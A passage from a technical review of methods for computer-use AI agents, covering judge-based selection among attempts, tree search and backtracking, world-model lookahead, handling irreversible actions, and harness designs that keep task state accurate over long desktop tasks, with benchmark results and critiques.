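Selection does not make the agent itself more consistent. An agent with a 60% chance of completing a task still has that chance on each attempt, so the user can't rely on it to complete the task on its own.

A system that makes ten attempts and uses a judge to select one can be more repeatable than the agent alone. With the imperfect judge in the earlier example, the system would complete such a task about 93% of the time and succeed three times in a row about 81% of the time, compared with 22% for three successes in a row by the agent alone. These figures assume the judge's errors are independent. If the judge always selects the same kind of wrong result, the system could be consistently wrong.

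The Behavior Judge paper reports average scores after selection but no pass^k, so it doesn't show how repeatable the selected results are. To measure that, a tester would have to treat the ten attempts and the judge's selection as one run, repeat the run several times and calculate pass^k from the selected results. Ten such runs would take 100 attempts per task.

### Ten attempts can send ten emails

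Deleting a virtual machine doesn't undo what the agent did outside it. If each of ten attempts sends an email, the recipient gets ten emails, whichever attempt the judge chooses. Attempts that share an online account can also interfere with each other, for example by adding items to the same shopping cart. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues list this as a limitation of Behavior Judge, and it applies to any method that runs several complete attempts.

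Selection is therefore easiest for work on local files. For an expense claim, the developer would need to copy the mailbox and the claims system, as well as the desktop, for each attempt. Alternatively, every attempt could stop at a draft, with only the judge's choice submitted. This works if the irreversible action comes at the end, but not if the agent has to email someone halfway through and wait for the reply.

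*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) avoids copies by simulating the attempts. A model predicts how the applications would respond to each action, the system scores the predicted outcomes, and only the attempt with the best score runs for real. On AppWorld, the set of simulated everyday apps, GPT-5.4's success rate in these real runs rose from 52.3% with one simulated attempt to 59.5% with four and 65.3% with 16. Wrong predictions can still make a bad attempt score well, and the chosen actions may not suit what the real application does.

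## Searching among actions during a task

A system that compares finished attempts can find a mistake only after the whole attempt has run. An agent can also weigh alternatives during the task. The simplest method compares several possible next actions and never goes back. Tree search actually carries out actions and returns to an earlier state when a path looks poor. Lookahead compares outcomes before the agent acts, using a world model that predicts the computer's state after a proposed action.

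### Choosing among proposed actions

*GTA1* (2025) describes a loop for choosing one action at a time. At each step, a planner model sees the request, the history and the current screenshot, and proposes several actions in words, such as "click the Submit button". A judge, which can be the same model, picks one. A grounding model converts the chosen words into screen coordinates, the harness carries out the click, and the loop starts again with a new screenshot. In the notation of *Beyond Binary* (2026), slightly simplified, the agent takes

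aₜ = the candidate a⁽ⁱ⁾ with the highest score s(g, hₜ, oₜ, a⁽ⁱ⁾),

where g is the request, hₜ the history, oₜ the current observation and s the judge's score.

In the expense claim, the planner might propose entering $1,846.00, entering $2,353.99 or reopening the Airbnb receipt. If the judge chose to reopen the receipt, the agent would take an extra step or two and probably avoid the error.

But a judge can also replace a right action with a wrong one. Suppose the agent's first choice is wrong at a share ε of steps. The judge corrects a share f of these wrong choices and spoils a share s of the right ones. The new error rate is

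ε′ = ε(1 − f) + (1 − ε)s.

On long tasks, a judge must very rarely replace a correct action with a wrong one. If it corrects 80% of wrong choices (f) and spoils 1% of right ones (s), an agent's error rate per step falls from 10% to 2.9%. But an agent that starts with a 1% error rate gets slightly worse, at 1.19%, and its chance of getting all 300 steps of a task right falls from 4.9% to 2.8%. If the judge spoiled only 0.1% of right choices, that chance would rise to about 41%.

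In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of judge on 360 OSWorld-Verified tasks. At each step, the model proposed three actions and then judged them itself. They also tried giving the agent a tutorial for each task, with step-by-step instructions and sometimes images. People had checked 110 of the tutorials by following them, and a model with web search wrote the other 250. The scores below are averages of three runs with at most 50 steps.

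| Model | One proposal | Three proposals and a judge | One proposal, with tutorial | Three proposals and a judge, with tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.5% | 32.5% | 45.6% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 44.9% | 47.4% | 51.7% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 65.1% | 68.2% | 71.0% |

With a tutorial, the judge helped all three models, but without one it helped only one and slightly hurt the other two. Most of the tutorial's benefit came from better proposals, since Qwen3-VL-32B still reached 55.4% with the judge when only the planner could read the tutorial. This makes sense because the judge can only pick from the actions the planner proposes.

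### Best-first search

Choosing one action at a time gives the agent no way to return to an option it rejected. Best-first search keeps those options in a list called the frontier. It works as follows:

1. The model proposes several actions for the current state.
2. A scorer estimates how promising each one is, and the system adds them to the frontier, along with the state each belongs to.
3. The system takes the highest-scoring action in the frontier. If that action belongs to an earlier state, the system first restores that state.
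4. The harness carries out the action, and the search continues from step 1 until the best option is to finish or the budget runs out.

Suppose an agent has to find the last day a user can return a pair of headphones to an online shop. The scores in this example are invented.

| Turn | Current page | New proposals | Best action in the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home | Help 0.70, Orders 0.60, Search 0.30 | Help |
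| 2 | Help | Returns policy 0.65, Live chat 0.20 | Returns policy |
| 3 | Returns policy | Warranty 0.25 | Orders, on the home page |
| 4 | Orders | Headphones order 0.90, Older orders 0.30 | Headphones order |
| 5 | Headphones order | Finish with the date shown 0.95 | Finish |

The returns policy allows 30 days from delivery but doesn't give the delivery date. The only new option on that page scores 0.25, so the system goes back to the home page and clicks Orders, which it had passed over at turn 1. The search takes four clicks and one return to an earlier page. An ordinary agent could also have clicked Back, but it would have had to notice the dead end and remember Orders on its own.

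The agent's choice of action depends on the scores. If the scorer had given Live chat 0.62, the agent would have contacted customer support before looking at the order, and going back to the home page would not have undone that.

Koh and colleagues introduced this approach for web agents in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024). They prompted a model to estimate the value of each state. To return to an earlier state, their system reset the environment and replayed the actions that had led there. With GPT-4o, it completed 19.2% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites. That score is now mainly of historical interest, but later systems still face the method's main weakness. Resetting and replaying works only if the agent has made no permanent changes.

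### Actions that the agent can't undo

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) separates a website's temporary state, such as the scroll position or an open menu, from its persistent state, such as saved records and cookies. The paper calls an action destructive if it changes the persistent state, so submitting a form counts even when the user wants it submitted. The WebOperator system handles destructive actions in four ways.

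Before a click, the system uses simple rules to estimate whether it could be destructive. Most buttons and the Enter key count as risky, while links and buttons labelled "back", "search" or "refresh" count as safe. After the click, the system checks which type of request the browser sent to the server. GET requests normally only read data, while POST, PUT, DELETE and PATCH requests usually change it.

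The search postpones destructive actions until it has tried the safe ones. It keeps at most one destructive action in the frontier, because carrying out that action would make the others irrelevant.

The system rehearses a return to an earlier page in a second browser tab. It first loads the web address of the nearest checkpoint, a page that looks the same after a refresh and has a different address from the page before it. From there, it repeats only the remaining steps, such as scrolling or filling in a field. Before each step, it compares the page with the copy it saved the first time. If they differ, it abandons the return and leaves the original tab as it was.

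**Restarting the tree.** After a permanent change, the system discards all earlier states and makes the current page the new root.

These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. The check after a click can detect a permanent change but can't reverse it. The two tabs also share the same account and server, so a rehearsal protects the page in the first tab but not the data on the server. If both checks miss a submission, replaying it could submit the form twice. False alarms are more common, since the second check confirmed only about 37% of the actions the first flagged. They mostly cause delay, which matters less than a missed deletion.

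In 2025, WebOperator completed 54.6% of WebArena tasks using GPT-4o and at most 20 steps. Its score rose from 24.4% with 5 steps to 42.7% with 10 and 48.4% with 15, but an agent without search would also complete more tasks with more steps. Dihan and colleagues ran a better test of the method on a subset of 155 tasks, adding one group of components at a time.

| Version | Tasks completed | Actions proposed per task |
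|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, one proposal per step | 47.7% | 9.3 |
| Impossible actions removed | 53.5% | 8.7 |
| Several varied proposals per step | 54.8% | 25.3 |
| Simple tree search | 51.6% | 24.8 |
| Detection of permanent changes, and checkpoints | 51.6% | 27.1 |
| Selection rule that weighs safety and progress | 58.7% | 29.7 |
| Rehearsal in a second tab | 60.0% | 31.3 |

Simple tree search completed five fewer tasks than the version before it. The full system completed eight more tasks than the best version without tree search, but the test had 155 tasks, so some of that gain could be luck. Most of the full system's improvement over simple tree search came from the rule for choosing which action to try next, while rehearsal added two tasks. The full system completed ten more tasks than the agent that made one valid proposal at a time, and it proposed 3.6 times as many actions.

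The basic agent's 47.7% is also far above the 19.2% that Koh and colleagues reported. The two figures cover different sets of tasks, but they suggest that much of WebOperator's lead over the older method does not come from search.

### Tree search on a desktop

On a desktop, an agent can return to an earlier state by reversing its actions through the interface or by restoring a saved copy of the virtual machine. It can't jump back to a web address, and saving a file can make a permanent change without sending a web request that would reveal it.

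In *BEAP-Agent*, Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found that when an agent notices an error, the cause is often several steps back, so undoing only the last action usually isn't enough. Their agent uses depth-first search. It follows one path until it gets stuck, then reverses its actions through the interface to return to the nearest state with an untried option. A planner divides the task into subtasks, an executor carries them out, and a tracker updates the plan and decides when to go back. After a return, the tracker checks that the screen is right, and the system records the failed path so that the new plan avoids it.

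The system used GPT-4o to plan and track progress, and the small model UI-TARS-1.5-7B to act. With at most 50 steps, it completed 28.2% of OSWorld's 369 tasks, about seven tasks more than the 26.3% it completed when Lu and colleagues switched off backtracking. Removing the tracker lowered the score to 23.6%, so keeping the plan up to date seems to have mattered more than backtracking. The agent tried to backtrack on 35.8% of tasks, and 65.5% of these attempts reached a valid state, after 2.72 steps on average. In the Chrome browser, over 80% of attempts succeeded.

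Agent Alpha, from Tang, Chen and Lan (2026), in *Agent Alpha*, explores more widely. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly walks down the tree of actions tried so far, adds new actions at the end, scores the results and updates the scores along the path. The standard rule for choosing an action a in state s is to take the one with the highest

Q(s, a) + c√(ln N(s) / N(s, a)),

where Q is the average score found after that action, N counts how often the search has visited the state or tried the action, and c is a constant. The second term is large for actions that the search has rarely tried, so it doesn't neglect them.

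Tang and colleagues replaced the average with the highest score found so far. Suppose the paths after one action score 0.9, −0.4 and −0.5, and those after another score 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. The averages, 0 and 0.2, favour the second action. The highest scores, 0.9 and 0.3, favour the first, which is the better choice because the agent needs only one path that works. A single overestimate by the judge can distort the highest score more than the average, but in their test the change raised the OSWorld score from 45.4% to 64.3%. It also helped to have the judge compare the results of several actions together. When the judge scored each result separately, the OSWorld score was 58.0%.

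The tests of Agent Alpha used GPT-5 mini, with up to five new actions per expansion and 20 rounds of search. The comparison system, Agent S3, made three complete attempts with the same model, chose one and scored 54.3%. Agent Alpha took an average of 1,117 seconds on the tasks it solved, while Agent S3 took 313. This makes the *Agent Alpha* abstract's claim that it performed better with equivalent compute doubtful.

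Agent Alpha solved 56 of the 165 tasks that Agent S3 failed. Overall it solved only 36 more tasks than Agent S3, so it must have failed about 20 that Agent S3 had solved. It helped least on tasks that span several applications, where it solved 7 of Agent S3's 58 failures (12%), compared with 49 of 107 (46%) on the other tasks.

Agent Alpha, using GPT-5.2, scored 77.3% overall, the highest in Tang and colleagues' comparison. Agent S3, choosing from ten attempts, scored 72.6%, and GTA1 scored 63.4%. Agent S3 did better on tasks that involved several applications, scoring 63.9% to Agent Alpha's 59.1%. The systems used different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search.

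### Letting the model choose where to resume

In these systems, a fixed rule decides where to search next. *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) lets the model decide. It uses one model in two roles. In the Execution role, the model works on the task, then either saves its state with a short summary or proposes a final answer. In the Reflection role, the model is given the summaries of all saved states, picks a state to resume and writes an instruction for what to do there. The harness restores that state and the history that led to it, leaving out the other branches. In the Reflection role, the model also decides whether to accept a proposed answer.

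For example, Reflection might return to an answer that the agent dismissed early, because a document found in another branch makes it more plausible. A score given to that state when the agent first left it would not account for that document.

Li and colleagues trained both roles together with a version of GRPO that treats a whole search as one attempt. Every decision in the search gets credit for the final result, with two exceptions when the search succeeds. A turn with a malformed or rejected command gets none of the reward, and on research questions, a turn spent looking for material outside its instruction loses a fifth of it. The trainer gives the model exactly the context it had when it made each decision.

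TreeFlex was tested on software repair and on research questions that require finding evidence across many documents, but not on graphical interfaces. On 150 research questions, a trained 4-billion-parameter model with TreeFlex scored 48.8%, compared with 41.5% for an ordinary agent with the same limit on context length. It made 30 calls per question to search for or read documents, while the ordinary agent made about 5. When the ordinary agent answered each question five times and took a majority vote, it made 27 calls and scored only 44.0%, so the extra calls alone don't explain the gain.

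On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, TreeFlex solved 54.9% after training. FoldAgent, which works on subtasks in temporary contexts and keeps only a report of each, solved 43.3%. A better prompt raised FoldAgent to 49.5% before training, slightly below the 51.1% that TreeFlex solved without training. After training, TreeFlex took 29 minutes per task, compared with 6 for FoldAgent.

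It isn't clear how much of TreeFlex's advantage comes from returning to earlier states. On software tasks, training raised the success rate from 51.1% to 54.9%, but the share of runs that returned to an earlier state fell from 43% to 12%. On research questions, the share of searches that branched ranged from 59% to 83% after three versions of the training, but scores differed by no more than about two points. Part of the benefit may come from a shorter, cleaner context, or from the review of proposed answers.

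TreeFlex needs to restore only text for research questions, and it restores a copy of the code for software tasks. A desktop agent would need a copy of the whole machine. *Returning to Development States* (2026), which studied such copies for coding agents, found them most useful when progress depends on databases, running services or installed software. Starting over was often enough for work that consists mainly of files. The paper identifies how to choose which state to return to as the main open problem.

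### Predicting the result before acting

If an action might be irreversible, the agent could try to predict its result first. WebDreamer (Gu et al., 2025) does this with an ordinary language model. The agent proposes several actions, and the model describes in words how the page would change after each one. The model can also predict a further action and its result. A judge then scores the predicted outcomes, and the agent carries out only the most promising action.

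For the online shop, the model might predict that "Returns policy" leads to general rules and "Orders" to a list of purchases with delivery dates. The agent could then choose "Orders" without first visiting either page. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such models, reports that short descriptions of changes worked about as well as predictions of whole pages when WebDreamer looked one or two steps ahead, but got worse fastest as it looked further.

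A prediction can look accurate and still omit the one thing the agent needs. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, removed either the target product or some irrelevant products from descriptions of a shop's pages. A standard measure of text similarity rated the version without the target product as closer to the original (0.97 against 0.86). They therefore trained their world model with a different reward:

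R = −|ℓ(predicted page) − ℓ(real page)|,

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token that a fixed reference agent gives to the recorded next action. The reward is highest when that action is equally likely on both pages.

One study tested lookahead on 200 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. At each step, the agent proposed five actions and chose one using a world model's predictions of their results, which took seven model calls. The success rate rose from 14.5% to 25.5% for Qwen3-8B, and from 19.0% to 26.5% for GPT-4o. With an ordinarily trained world model, the rates were already 24.0% and 26.0%, so the new training reward added only three successful tasks for Qwen3-8B and one for GPT-4o. The study did not test choosing among five actions without predictions, so some of the gain may come from having more options.

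Nguyen and colleagues did include that comparison. They also replaced the world model with perfect predictions. Their system saved the virtual machine, carried out each proposed action, took real screenshots of the next one to three steps, and then restored the machine. The judge saw those screenshots before choosing. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-32B.

| What the judge saw | At most 15 steps | At most 50 steps |
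|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 43.8% | 47.4% |
| WebDreamer's text predictions, one step ahead | 41.4% | 47.0% |
| Real screens, one step ahead | 44.7% | 46.8% |
| Real screens, two steps ahead | 48.0% | 50.6% |
| Tutorial, no prediction | 51.7% | 57.4% |
| Tutorial and real screens, two steps ahead | 51.6% | 57.7% |
| Tutorial and real screens, three steps ahead | 50.5% | 58.0% |

Seeing two real steps ahead added 3 to 4 points when there was no tutorial, but even perfect predictions made almost no difference when there was a tutorial. In an analysis of 2,116 failures with real screens, the most common problem was that the agent misjudged whether it had completed the task. The judge also often chose an action that had already failed. All the judges were fairly small models from one family, without special training, so better judges might use the predictions more effectively.

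In *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents*, Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) raised GPT-5.6's success rate on the AndroidWorld phone tasks from 54.5% to 61.6% by adding a scorer trained to pick the right action from a list. During training, the scorer also had to predict an encoding of the next screen, but it skips that prediction when the agent is running. Two systems that generated complete future screens gave mixed results and took about 2 to 18 times as long as the agent alone.

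In a separate test with Qwen3-VL-8B, Yu and colleagues' scorer raised success from 27.7% to 36.4% without learning to predict the next screen. Training it to predict the next screen as well raised success to 40.2%, so more than two thirds of the gain came from learning to choose actions. For a developer who can train a small model, a good scorer is probably worth trying before a generator of future screens.

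Another option is to offer the world model as a tool and let the agent decide when to use it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, January 2026) tested this with nine models on tasks including games, navigation and robot manipulation, but not computer use. The world model for these tasks was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. Even so, GPT-5's average success rate rose only from 47% to 48%, while GPT-4o's fell from 40% to 36% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 35% to 27%.

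GPT-5 used the simulator in 21% of cases and Llama 4 Maverick in nearly all, so the number of calls doesn't explain the poor results. Some agents planned repeatedly without making progress. When Qian and colleagues required a simulation before every action, average performance fell further. They suggest having the agent simulate several options and compare them, which is closer to what Huang and colleagues did in WebShop.

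### Does search work on long tasks?

A task of several hundred steps offers more chances to correct an error but makes search more expensive. With three options at each step, there are 59,049 possible paths through ten steps, so the scorer has to rule out nearly all of them. Lookahead avoids exploring whole paths but still multiplies the number of model calls at each step. In OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 took an average of 190 steps with one action per step. Seven calls per step would bring that to 1,330 calls, and if each cost as much as an ordinary step, an attempt would cost about $530 instead of $76.

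Going back also gets slower as the number of actions grows. If the system has to replay 250 actions and wait three seconds after each, the pauses alone take over 12 minutes. Restoring a saved copy of the virtual machine avoids the replay, and Nguyen and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the states they compared differed after restoration. But the copy includes only what is inside the machine. If a message arrived after the save, restoring the machine might remove it from the screen while it remains on the server.

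A world model's predictions become less reliable the further ahead it predicts. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and errors are independent, a ten-step prediction is entirely right about 60% of the time and a 50-step prediction about 8%. In WebShop, Qwen3-8B solved 29 tasks in the real shop. Huang and colleagues then had it work out its actions for those tasks inside an ordinary world model. When they replayed these actions in the real shop, only 10 of the 29 tasks succeeded. Their new training raised this to 14. The tasks averaged only about ten steps.

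Actually executing the actions avoids such errors, but the scorer still has access to only part of the computer's state. If the agent enters the nightly charge instead of the total at step 60, the form looks fine, so nothing triggers the search to backtrack. If the agent notices the mistake at step 290, it can just correct the amount, whereas returning to step 60 would discard 230 steps of mostly correct work. Backtracking makes more sense when an error has made the later work useless, such as when the agent has edited the wrong file.

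Going back can also lose information. An agent may find an account code on a path it later abandons and still need the code after returning to the earlier state. The harness has to carry such information over, as TreeFlex does through its summaries.

None of the studies cited here compares a computer-use agent with and without search on tasks of several hundred steps. WebOperator stopped at 20 steps, and BEAP-Agent and the tests by Nguyen and colleagues stopped at 50. Agent Alpha's successful runs averaged about eight steps. TreeFlex's software runs averaged 113 turns but didn't involve a graphical interface. The case for search on long desktop tasks is therefore an extrapolation, and Agent Alpha's weak results on tasks that span applications count against it.

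A fair test would run the same model on OSWorld 2.0 with and without search, and give the version without search the same budget for complete attempts. Until someone does this, it seems sensible to limit search to short stretches of a task that the agent can safely repeat. For the expense claim, the developer could save the machine's state before the agent starts the form, let the agent explore ways to fill in a local draft, and turn search off before it submits anything.

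## Keeping task state accurate over a long run

Restoring a saved machine brings back the computer's state, but an agent can still be wrong about what that state is. Agents in the *OSWorld 2.0* tests had particular trouble with state they couldn't see on the current screen. Over hundreds of steps, an agent has to keep track of the task's constraints, the facts it has found, the items it has finished, its unsaved work and the changes other people have made.

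Suppose a team asks an agent to fill in a purchase order for the 24 items on the team's equipment list and leave the order as a draft.

| What has to survive (invented task) | Example | Seen at step | Needed at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | The purchasing policy requires prices without tax | 8 | 40 to 150 |
| Fact | The supplier's account number is 48213, according to an old invoice | 14 | 155 |
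| Finished items | Lines 1 to 17 are in the form | 40 to 110 | 111 |
| Unsaved work | The agent has made six edits since it last saved | Not on screen | Before it closes the form |
| Change by someone else | A message replaces the monitors with a cheaper model | 90 | 130 |

If the harness keeps only the 20 most recent screenshots, the invoice leaves the agent's view at step 34. When the agent reaches the account number field at step 155, it has only the screens from steps 136 to 155. The number is still in its text history if it wrote "the account number is 48213" at step 14. If it instead wrote "found the account number, now opening the order form", it has to reopen the invoice or guess, and a form with a wrong guess would still look complete.

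Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *MyPCBench*, sorted 884 failed requirements from six models working on a simulated personal desktop. In 354 cases the agent stopped too early, and in 323 it never opened an application that the task required. Only 47 involved unsaved or unexported work. These counts suggest that a list of unfinished items is more useful than a reminder to save, although an agent can stop early without having forgotten anything.

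### How many screenshots to keep

Keeping every screenshot would preserve the invoice, but the model must then process the whole history at each step. Over n steps, it processes n(n + 1)/2 screenshots in total if the harness keeps them all, and wn − w(w − 1)/2 if it keeps only the latest w. For a 300-step task, that is 45,150 screenshots without a limit and 5,810 with a limit of 20. Old screenshots can also mislead the model by showing values that have since changed.

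The agent in *Qwen-CUA* keeps up to 20 screenshots. When a new screenshot would exceed that limit, the harness folds the oldest ten, replacing each with a fixed text placeholder but leaving the agent's reasoning and actions in place. The first fold happens at step 21 and leaves 11 screenshots. The next happens at step 31, after the number has grown back to 20.

Folding in blocks reduces computation. A model can reuse its earlier calculations for the start of a history as long as that part stays exactly the same. Dropping one screenshot per step changes an early part of the history every time, so the model has to reprocess everything after it. With blocks of ten, this happens once every ten steps. The same folding rule produces the slices used in reinforcement learning. It needs no summarising model, so it can't introduce a false summary, but it also can't preserve a number that the agent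 never wrote down.

*Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Huawei's openJiuwen project that keeps only three screenshots. When a task moves between two windows, three screenshots usually include the latest view of each. To make up for keeping so few, the harness leaves facts about the machine at the start of the history and repeats a short briefing at the end before every model call, because models tend to overlook material in the middle of long inputs.

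The harness also tracks things that no screenshot shows. It reports to the agent how many of its 100 permitted actions remain. After six edits in a window, it reminds the agent to save. After three identical failures it suggests a different approach, and after six it blocks the action. These counts can be wrong too. The harness recognises a save only by its keyboard shortcut, so an agent that saves through a menu may get a reminder it doesn't need.

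The team tested this design with Claude Opus 5 on the 93 OSWorld-Verified tasks that involve several applications.

| Screenshots kept | Briefing, reminders and other signals | Score | Runs stopped at the action limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | On | 89.5% | 2 |
| One | Off | 82.9% | 7 |
| All | Off | 84.0% | 3 |

Losing the signals could explain most of the drop in score in both reduced versions. Neither version has the signals, and their scores differ by the equivalent of one task, even though one keeps a single screenshot and the other keeps them all. The openJiuwen team suggests that one screenshot is too few and all of them are too many. Testing a version with three screenshots and no signals would separate the two effects.

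Each version also ran only once. If the scores were as noisy as those Yang, Qu and colleagues measured for a weaker model on OSWorld-Verified, the difference between two runs of 93 tasks would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. A stronger agent's scores probably vary less, but a difference of 5.5 to 6.6 points is still modest evidence.

### A task record outside the conversation

Instead of relying on the history, a harness can keep a separate record of the task and update it as the work proceeds. *LongHorizon-Harness* describes a loop with three roles, usually all played by the same model:

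1. The manager reads the request, the record and the earlier audit reports, then defines one subtask with criteria for completing it. It has no access to the computer.
2. The executor carries out the subtask, starting with a fresh context that contains the record but none of the earlier screenshots. It has up to 30 minutes.
3. The auditor inspects the computer without changing it. It receives the executor's report but not its reasoning, and has to find its own evidence.
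4. The manager updates the record from the audit, and the harness discards the executor's history.

The loop runs for at most 25 rounds. The record contains requirements, facts and artifacts (files or other outputs), and marks each as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. After step 110 of the purchase order, the record might look like this.

| Entry (invented task) | Type | Status | Evidence |
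|---|---|---|---|
| Prices exclude tax | Requirement | Pending | Policy document |
| The account number is 48213 | Fact | Completed | Auditor opened the invoice |
| Lines 1 to 17 of the order | Artifact | Completed | Auditor compared the saved draft with the list |
| Line 20 uses the cheaper monitors | Requirement | Pending | Message received at 10:42 |

The next executor can start at line 18 without seeing the first 110 steps. The executor's claim to have finished a line is not enough to mark it completed.

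The best test of this design used WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that need both a graphical interface and a command line. Qwen 3.7-Plus running in Claude Code (Anthropic's coding harness) passed 59 tasks (51.8%). Adding the loop around the same model and harness raised this to 92 tasks (80.7%), a gain far too large to be due to chance. A pass means a score of at least 0.8 from a model judge, which is a looser standard than binary completion. The average score rose from 0.70 to 0.84, and the agent used 2.3 times as many tokens with the loop.

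In one of these tasks, a dialog in the network analysis program Wireshark stopped responding. The plain agent noticed but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps, and scored 0.59. With the loop, the record listed the failed dialog and the evidence still missing, so later executors looked for that evidence elsewhere, and the score was 0.92. Another task required screenshots of a spreadsheet's errors before and after a repair. The plain agent repaired the file before it had taken all the "before" screenshots. With the loop, the record listed the missing screenshots as pending, and the executor took them before repairing the file.

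On OSWorld 2.0, the loop raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's binary completion from 2.8% to 8.3% (three workflows to nine) and its partial score from 21.5% to 35.2%. This comparison is weaker because only the version with the loop had a shell for running text commands. Three of the six additional workflows involved a screen that keeps changing. A script can help an agent react to those changes, but a better record probably doesn't.

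On a subset of 34 workflows, Claude Opus 4.7's binary completion rate rose from 20.6% to 35.3%, and its partial score rose from 55.8% to 66.9%. The abstract gives slightly different binary figures, but the scores for individual tasks support these. The model gained eight completed workflows but lost three that the plain agent had completed. On two of those three, the score fell from 1 to 0. An exact test on the 11 changes gives a p-value of 0.23, so the gain in completed workflows could be luck.

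### Reading program state directly

An agent can also avoid losing what was on the screen by depending on the screen less. In *StateAct*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) built a harness whose main agent reads and edits files and application data with code. The main agent has no mouse or keyboard, so it hands subtasks that need the screen to a specialist agent that can use both. A second specialist handles web pages by reading their underlying structure.

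A screenshot doesn't show everything about a computer's state. Two different states can produce the same image, and no model can tell them apart from that image alone. For example, a spreadsheet cell that displays 1,240 may contain that number or the formula =SUM(B2:B6). An agent using the mouse could find out by clicking on the cell, but it may not do so. With one line of code, it could read the contents directly.

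Direct file access can also give an agent outdated information, because the file on disk doesn't include unsaved edits in an open application. If the agent edits that file with a script, the application may later save over its changes. The screen is also a better place to check results that involve images or page layouts.

StateAct preserves the state of the task in a checklist, which it keeps outside the history and shows to the main agent on every turn. It gives each specialist a fresh context, and summarises the oldest part of the main agent's history when its context fills up. Before the agent finishes, a separate model inspects the saved result. All the versions below used Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0.

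| Version | Binary completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Published screenshot agent | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| StateAct | 26.9% | 61.6% |
| No final inspection | 23.1% | 57.5% |
| No checklist or summarising | 21.3% | 58.7% |
| Main agent uses the screen itself, with no screen specialist | 18.5% | 51.3% |
| Shell only, with no specialists or final inspection | 15.7% | 45.9% |

A StateAct attempt cost about $7.80, compared with $72 for the screenshot agent, so each completed workflow cost about $29 instead of $350. StateAct took more model turns (155 compared with 103), but its output was a little under half as long. Most of the saving presumably came from sending the model far fewer images.

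The gain of 6.3 points in binary completion amounts to about seven workflows, which is suggestive but not conclusive. StateAct made little difference on the short tasks of OSWorld-Verified, where binary completion was 78.4% with StateAct and 77.3% without it, and the partial score was 81.9% and 80.9%, respectively. This fits the idea that tracking state matters more on long tasks. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 2.8 points of binary completion on OSWorld 2.0 but only half a point of partial score.

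Yang, Jian and colleagues take the fifth row of the table as evidence that acting on program state contributes most. But by their description, the main agent in that version gained a mouse and keyboard and lost the specialist, and they don't mention removing its code tools. The drop may therefore show the benefit of keeping screenshots out of the main agent's history, or of discouraging it from clicking. In the bottom row, a shell alone did worse than screenshots alone.

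The screen still matters a good deal. The main agent used the screen specialist on only 28 of the 108 workflows, yet replacing that specialist with a weaker model cut the partial score from 61.6% to 43.2%. Those 28 workflows would have had to lose an average of 71 points each to account for the whole drop, which is hardly possible. Either the agent called the weaker specialist on more workflows, or something else differed between the runs.

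### Checking the machine before acting

A task record can be wrong from the first step if the agent assumes a file exists or the installed program has a certain feature. The openJiuwen harness begins by listing the installed applications, open windows and files. A model told not to change anything then looks up notes on the relevant software, inspects whatever the request names, and writes a briefing for the main agent. It can declare the task impossible only if it gives evidence. If it quotes a rule from the notes, the harness inserts the whole paragraph so that the rule keeps any conditions, such as "only in the image editor".

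When the openJiuwen team removed this stage on 50 tasks, the number solved fell from 50 to 47. The agent still recognised all 14 impossible tasks. It failed one possible task by declaring it impossible, and two because it missed conventions in the notes, such as that "the current directory" means the directory of the open terminal. In this small test, checking first helped mainly by supplying the right conventions. The team wrote most of the general rules in the agent's instructions in response to failures it had observed. If those failures occurred on OSWorld tasks, the agent may do less well on unfamiliar work.

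The same harness returns a new screenshot after every successful mouse or keyboard action in a named window, along with a mark showing that the action went through. It also checks that the right window is active. Without these three features, the agent solved 47 of 49 tasks instead of all 49, though neither failure was due to a missing check. But on the 26 tasks in the image editor GIMP, the agent requested 195 screenshots instead of 61, and the estimated cost rose by 57%.

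### When code and batched actions help

Code can replace many clicks. For example, a shell command can search a thousand emails without opening any of them. But agents don't always choose well between writing code and using the screen. On MyPCBench's 184 tasks, adding Bash (a common shell) cut Qwen-CUA's average turns from 63.6 to 49.1 but also lowered its score from 58.7% to 55.1%. The next table shows the share of tasks in which the agent met every requirement. The first two rows come from *Qwen-CUA* and the rest from Jang and colleagues.

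| Model | Screen only | Screen and shell |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-CUA | 58.7% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3.7 | 51.6% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.9% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18.5% | 19.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 4.3% | 2.7% |

Scores from the two sources aren't comparable. For example, *Qwen-CUA* reports 47.3% for GPT-5.5 without a shell. Qwen-CUA's loss of about seven tasks could be chance, but Qwen3.7's loss of about 18 is harder to explain that way. *Qwen-CUA* attributes these losses to poor switching between the two tools and expects training to fix them.

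GPT-5.5 gained from the shell only because its instructions told it to use commands for reading and calculating, and the screen for the requested actions. In a preliminary run without that advice, its partial score was about 24 points below the screen-only result. In that run, it tended to find the answer with commands and stop before carrying out the requested actions. The smallest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, often mixed up the two tools' formats and wrote commands the harness couldn't run.

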